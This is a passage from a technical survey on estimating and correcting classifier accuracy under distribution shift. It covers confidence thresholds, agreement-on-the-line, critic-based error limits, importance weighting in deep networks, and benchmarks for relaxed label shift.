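A change in the reliable feature can break this match. Suppose its strength in the target ranges only from 1 to 3.5. Among inputs where the spurious feature is misleading, the classifier is now wrong on 80%, but only 60% fall below the threshold. If these make up half of all inputs, true accuracy is 60% and ATC predicts 70%. A smaller narrowing, to between 1 and 6, would preserve the match because the errors and the inputs below the threshold would increase equally. The change in the feature's range could be detected from unlabeled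 inputs, but ATC uses only confidence.

### Agreement between models

A developer with several models for the same task can also compare their predictions. Across many models, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy often falls close to a straight line, but fitting that line directly requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of those networks agree on source and target data usually lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the developer can use it to estimate the line without labeling target data.

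Their method fits a line to the agreement rates and uses it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. It first rescales the percentages with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which straightens the relationship. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts about 66% on the newly collected test set, while the line through the models' true accuracies gives about 64%. The more accurate of the method's two versions also uses each model's own agreement with the others and needs at least three models, which can be snapshots from a single training run.

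Unlike ATC, agreement-on-the-line can be checked without labels. If the agreement rates don't lie close to a line, the developer has reason to distrust the estimate. On tissue slides from a new hospital, for example, the line fitted poorly and the error was 5.5 points. ATC's error there was 11.9 points, and it had no such check to reveal the problem. Agreement-on-the-line had a lower error than ATC on eight of ten shifts. ATC was clearly better on the new ImageNet test set, with an error of 1.1 points against 2.1. Baek and colleagues averaged these errors over many models, including weak ones, for which ATC tends to be less accurate.

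The method needs models that make different mistakes. Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers adapt with a little further training, and several adapted copies of one model may be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: starting the final layer from different random values, changing the order of the training data, and training on different subsets of it. Only varying the final layer's starting values reliably produced matching lines. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, estimates made this way were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 36% for different subsets and 37% for different orders.

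With random final layers and several base models, the agreement method had a relative error of 4% on questions about Amazon reviews, compared with 24% for ATC. ATC again had the lower error on the new ImageNet test set, at 3% compared with 8%. These relative errors can't be compared directly with the percentage points above. The comparison favors the agreement method because it leaves out shifts where agreement was only weakly linear, although a developer could screen out those shifts in the same way.

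### From an estimate to a cautious limit

Average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but overestimates are more dangerous for a hospital deciding whether to keep using a classifier. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that ATC overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts they tested, by an average of 8.4 points.

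"(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy" proposes an upper limit on target error. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The critic's predictions serve as a pessimistic guess at the true labels. If the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the deployed classifier on 25% of target inputs but only 3% of source inputs, the limit is 10 + 25 − 3 = 32%, plus a sampling term.

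The limit holds if the critic's difference in disagreement is at least as large as the one the true labels would produce. This can't be checked without target labels, but Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable because the critic is chosen to make this difference large and the true labels are not. They also assume that an input has the same correct label in source and target. The critic is a linear model that uses either the deployed network's internal features or only its raw class scores. Using the scores gives a tighter limit.

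| Method | Average error, in points | Shifts on which accuracy was not overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 | 100% |

The table excludes networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which try to make source and target inputs indistinguishable to the network. A critic that can't tell the two groups apart can't easily agree with the network on one and disagree on the other. For these networks, the limit based on class scores held on only 75% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried making ATC and similar estimators more cautious by adjusting their predictions by an amount chosen on other datasets. The adjusted estimators still overestimated accuracy more often than intended, and their average error was higher than the critic's.

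*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) makes the critic's estimate less pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, the original method rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing on similar inputs. ODD uses a domain classifier to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. In Mishra and Liu's tests, this lowered the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the limit held on only 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%. The sampling term in both methods allows for a 1% chance of failure, so a failure rate of nearly 7% suggests that ODD's additional assumptions do not always hold. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap.

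### A threshold for each class

ATC's single threshold can also give wrong estimates when some classes are much rarer than others. Suppose a skin classifier predicts "harmless mole" in 90% of cases and is right in 90% of those, and predicts "melanoma" in the other 10% and is right in 60% of those. Overall accuracy is 87%. A single threshold might match this figure by putting 92% of the mole predictions and 42% of the melanoma predictions above it. If half of the target predictions are "melanoma" and both kinds are as accurate as before, true accuracy is 75% but ATC predicts 67%. A separate threshold for each predicted class would give the correct 75%.

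MOVAL, a tool described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), calibrates each predicted class separately. On three image-classification tasks with unbalanced classes, separate thresholds lowered ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. With temperature scaling, also fitted by class, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points. Both the gain and the remaining error can be larger when rare classes become common. On a test set containing only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise calibration reduced the average error of the methods tested from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be of much use.

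Li and colleagues also average several confidence-based estimates. They report an error of 3.1 points for this ensemble and 4.9 for the best existing method. But plain ATC's error was 4.4 points in their other comparison. The two comparisons evidently average the results differently, so it is hard to judge how much better the ensemble is than ATC.

MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. For a rare disease, a classifier that always predicts "healthy" can have high accuracy and zero sensitivity. MOVAL is designed mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues recommend checking it on a small labeled sample when the shift may have changed how the classifier's confidence relates to its correctness.

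### Where ATC stands now

ATC remains a strong baseline for a developer with one model and no time to train others. In the tests by Rosenfeld and Garg, its error was 6.7 points, compared with 6.9 for Confidence Optimal Transport, a newer confidence-based method. With several models available, agreement-on-the-line is usually more accurate and shows when its estimates may be unreliable. When classes are unbalanced, setting a separate threshold for each class improves the estimates with little extra effort. No comparison covers all of these methods, and Li and colleagues leave adding agreement-on-the-line to MOVAL for future work. When overestimating accuracy could be dangerous, ATC is a poor choice on its own, and a critic-based limit is safer.

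### Language models with no source data

All these estimators of target accuracy need labeled source data. Someone who asks a general-purpose language model to predict, say, a medical risk from a patient's record may have no labeled examples, and so cannot set ATC's threshold. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, testing four models on 316 yes-or-no prediction tasks drawn from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transportation. In 285 of the tasks, the model had to predict a column other than the table's usual outcome.

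They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the outcomes usually predicted from the tables, GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72, with a range from about chance to above 0.9. The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabeled data was a better guide to which tasks it would do well on than the model's rating of its own skill. The spread of the predictions is worth checking partly because a failing model sometimes gives nearly the same answer for every row.

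A language model's good performance on one column of a table was weak evidence that it would do well on another. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, partly because some columns are harder for any model to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of a conventional model trained on labels, differences between tables explained 53% of the variation. So a company that tests a language model on survey questions it already has answers to can't assume the model will perform similarly on the question it wants to fill in.

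The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and on many tasks consistently too high or too low. Even so, predictions closer to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate, especially on tasks the model was good at, so users could often have a person check the less certain cases. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Ren and colleagues suggest using these signals to choose which tasks to develop further, but recommend testing on labeled data when the stakes are high.

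## Correcting a model for the shift

A developer who suspects that a classifier has lost accuracy on the target can try to correct it without collecting new labels. The standard method is importance weighting, in which the developer retrains the model on the source data but gives each example more or less weight depending on how common such examples are in the target.

### Weighting the training examples

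Training lowers a model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to an example's correct label. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, which is q(y)/p(y) under label shift and q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the weighted loss on source data then equals, on average, the ordinary loss on target data. Under label shift, Black Box Shift Estimation can estimate the weights.

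Weights clearly matter for a simple model that can't avoid making errors. In the cough example, 90 of every 1,000 source patients cough and are ill, and another 90 cough but are well. A model whose only input is the cough must misclassify one of these groups. If the share of patients who are ill falls from 10% to 5%, each ill patient gets a weight of 0.5 and each well patient about 1.06. The two groups then count as 45 and 95, so the weighted model predicts "well" for patients who cough. If the share rises to 30% instead, the groups count as 270 and 70, and the model predicts "ill".

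The method can be unstable in small samples because a few examples with large weights may dominate the result. As one remedy, Kimura and Hino describe raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of ½, for example, reduces a weight of 100 to 10. This makes training more stable, but the weighted loss no longer matches the target loss exactly.

### Why the weights fade in deep networks

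Byrd and Lipton asked whether importance weighting also works for deep networks. A large network can usually classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to get some examples wrong to get others right. If the weights still have an effect, it must come from how training proceeds.

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus that of the other class. For large margins this is close to e⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps raising the margins long after every training example is classified correctly.

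A weight of 256 has the same effect on this loss as a fixed change in the margin:

256 · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln 256) ≈ e^−(m − 5.5)

The heavily weighted example is treated as if its margin were 5.5 lower. This makes a big difference when margins are around 5, but hardly any when they are in the hundreds.

For example, a model might have one input and two training examples, one from each class, at −1 and +1, with a weight of 256 on the example at −1. If the score rises by 10 for each unit of input, the loss is lowest with the boundary at about 0.28, which is farther from the heavily weighted example than from the other. If the score rises by 100 per unit, the loss is lowest with the boundary at about 0.03. As training makes the scores steeper, the boundary moves toward the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

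Earlier work had proved a general version of this for linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training moves toward the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends only on where the examples lie, so adding 255 copies of one of them would not move it. Byrd and Lipton suspected that ordinary deep networks behave similarly.

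### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

They trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs depended strongly on the weights, but by the end there was no clear relationship. The same happened on images from CIFAR-10's other eight classes.

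The final models also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random starting points. The comparison is not quite even, because Byrd and Lipton first combined nine runs for each weighting by majority vote, which removes some of the random variation. Still, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

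A clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common dogs become, so perhaps the weights should have no effect. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. An image that looked like a cat now had a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", so any weight above 19 in favor of dogs should have made "dog" the best prediction for every image. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize the flipped labels too.

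The language model BERT gave similar results when trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Short training may also explain why weighted training worked for Lipton and colleagues in 2018. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for only 10 epochs, while Byrd and Lipton found that the weights' effect on accuracy could take up to 200 epochs to disappear.

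Some standard training techniques preserved part of the effect. L2 regularization, which penalizes large values of a network's internal parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. L2 regularization is an awkward remedy because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody knows which strength is correct.

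Leaving out some of one class's training images did change the predictions. Unlike lowering their weight, this removes examples that would otherwise constrain the decision boundary. Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative to weighting when there is plenty of data.

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment on a smaller scale and found that the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularization restored some of the effect when the classes were equally common, but did not help when one was rarer. Vo also tested weighting under covariate shift, but all the models scored about 50% on a two-class task, no better than guessing, so this test is uninformative.

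### Making weights count again

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that weights change how fast a linear model approaches the max-margin boundary, but not where it ends up. Their upper bound on the remaining distance is proportional to 1/log t after t training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. This fits the experiments, in which the weights' effect faded slowly. They also proved that the weights have a lasting effect if no boundary can separate the classes.

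Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as when a method repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. They proved that very wide networks trained with such weights end up close to networks trained without weights. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy considerably.

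Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, proposed changing the loss instead. For a large margin m, their loss falls like 1/m rather than e⁻ᵐ. Weighting an example by 256 is then equivalent to dividing its margin by 256, and the effect does not fade as margins grow. In the two-example model, the best boundary under this loss is at about 0.88, however steep the scores become.

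They tested this on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training but equal numbers in the test, and on photographs of faces in which some combinations of sex and hair color were rare. With weights, the new loss was up to 9 points more accurate than cross-entropy. It did even better with weights larger than the usual ratio, so the developer still has to tune them. In one theoretical setting, the best weight is roughly the cube of that ratio. Leaving out examples of the common class was also competitive with the new loss.

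Two newer papers help explain when ordinary weighting is useful. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare ones by step 150, and the rare ones from each other by step 183. With weights, it had progressed evenly on all of them by step 70. In their mathematical model, both kinds of training end at the same solution, so weighting helps a developer who stops early.

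Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which the developer retrains only the last layer. This layer often has too few parameters to separate the retraining examples, so weights do have a lasting effect. In their model, which assumes bell-shaped classes and squared loss, the weight that equalizes the error rates of two classes is

r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

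where π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the ratio is 4 but the right weight is 7. With fewer than 2.5 examples per feature, no weight is large enough to make the error rates equal.

### Relaxed label shift

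Class weights correct only for changed proportions, but under relaxed label shift the appearance of each class also changes somewhat. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the example of hospitals with different equipment, whose images of the same disease look different. In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues limit the change within each class to a small amount ε:

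max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

Here D is some measure of distance between two distributions. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that ε is hard to check with limited data, so the definition describes the kind of problem they mean rather than a condition a developer could test. The benchmark uses shifts between existing datasets, and these may not all be small. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* judges from visual inspection that even CIFAR-10 and its newly collected test set may differ too much.

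*RLSbench* combines 14 datasets, including photographs, satellite images, tissue slides, online comments, and records of income and hospital readmission. The datasets provide 56 pairs of source and target data. Garg and colleagues varied the target's class proportions at five levels of severity, the lowest of which added no change, with two random draws at each level. This gave 560 pairs, on which they trained over 30,000 models.

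The lab's researchers tested 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabeled target inputs to make a source-trained model work better on the target. Some are domain-adversarial methods, which train the network to represent source and target inputs similarly. Self-training methods train the model on its own predicted labels for target inputs, called pseudo-labels. Test-time methods adjust only a few parameters of an already trained model.

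These methods often did better than the unadapted source-only classifier when class proportions changed little, but most did worse than it when the changes were severe. On images, the only exception was Noisy Student, a self-training method. Methods designed for relaxed label shift also often did worse than the source-only classifier.

The failure is easiest to explain for domain-adversarial methods. Suppose that 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill. If the method makes the two groups look identical to the network, the network must predict illness equally often in both. A network that flags exactly the 10% of source patients who are ill will therefore flag only 10% of target patients, and will miss at least four-fifths of the ill ones.

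### The two-step correction

Garg and colleagues propose a correction that works with almost any adaptation method. The first step balances the classes during training. Before each epoch, the developer draws equal numbers of source examples from every class. The current model assigns pseudo-labels to the target inputs, and the developer draws equal numbers from each predicted class. The adaptation method then trains on two samples with similar class proportions, so it can adapt mainly to differences in appearance.

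The second step adjusts the finished model to the target's actual class proportions. The developer estimates these from the model's predictions, using methods such as those for strict label shift, then multiplies each class probability by the estimated proportion of that class and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their estimated target proportions are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.14 and 0.86, so the prediction changes from the first class to the second. For a model trained on unbalanced classes, the multiplier would be the target proportion divided by the training proportion.

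When class proportions changed a lot, the two steps together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. When the proportions did not change, the steps affected accuracy by less than half a point. The second step slightly reduced the accuracy of a few methods when the change in proportions was small.

No method was best on every kind of data. FixMatch, a self-training method, did best on images, and CDANN, a domain-adversarial method, did best on tables. On text, the source-only classifier with adjusted outputs did best. For image models that use batch normalization, recalculating its statistics on target data was a strong alternative when combined with the two steps, and it took little compute.

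Balancing relies on pseudo-labels, which may be least reliable when the shift is large. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that balancing the target by pseudo-labels lowered average per-class accuracy by about 1% on Office-Home, one of the datasets in *RLSbench*. The proportion estimates assume strict label shift, which does not hold here. Garg and colleagues found that the estimates still helped, but that better ones would have helped more. Methods that estimate accuracy, such as ATC, offer a rough check on the corrected model, but they also make assumptions.

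### Choosing when to stop

A developer also has to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Garg and colleagues made both choices using accuracy on held-out source data, because the target data is assumed to have no labels. Choosing the stopping point with target labels would have raised accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. On text, the gain would have been about 2 points without the two-step correction and negligible with it.

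These differences are as large as many of the gains from the correction itself, so choosing the stopping point with target labels can make a method look much better than it would be in practice. *SKADA-Bench* (2024), another comparison of adaptation methods, found that several of the original papers tuned their methods on target data, while others did not make clear which data they used.

One alternative under covariate shift is to weight the errors on held-out source data, as in the cough example, and choose the model with the lowest weighted error. The effect of these weights can't fade, because they are used only to measure a model's errors, not to train it. But the weights have to be accurate, and the error estimate can be noisy if a few of them are very large.

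### Weights during training and after it

Byrd and Lipton found that class weights have almost no effect after enough training, while Garg and colleagues improved accuracy by reweighting classes. These results are compatible because the weights are applied at different stages. Byrd and Lipton put them in the training loss, where they change what the network learns, but further training can undo their effect by raising the margins. The second step in *RLSbench* changes the outputs after training, so further training can't undo it.

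The balancing step happens during training, and drawing an example more often is much like giving it a higher weight. Garg and colleagues saw no difference when they balanced only the source data for the source-only classifier, but most of their source datasets were already balanced. Balancing probably helps the adaptation methods because it changes which target inputs they learn from or match to the source.

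Adjusting the outputs has a related weakness, because it works properly only if the probabilities are calibrated. In the example above, multiplying by 0.1 and 0.9 shifts the difference between the two class scores by ln 9, or about 2.2, which is enough to reverse a 60% prediction but lowers a 99.99% prediction only to 99.91%. If long training has made the network that confident about nearly everything, including its mistakes, the adjustment will change few predictions. The developer can reduce this problem by calibrating the network first, for example with temperature scaling.

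Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. They treated pneumonia as 99 times as important as the other classes, either by weighting it during training or by training normally and adjusting the outputs afterward. They judged both by the same weighted loss, which was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with adjusted outputs. Adjusting the outputs gave a lower loss after every epoch and in every run.

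Both approaches performed best within the first ten epochs, so fading does not explain this result. Autor and colleagues argue that a heavy weight on pneumonia pushes the model to give it a high probability on almost any X-ray, so that learning to tell the X-rays apart lowers the training loss by less. The difference was smaller when they measured diagnoses instead of probabilities, with an improvement of about 6% for pneumonia and none for two of the other conditions. They studied training when some errors are worse than others and did not test a shift between source and target, but class weights enter the training loss in the same way in both cases.
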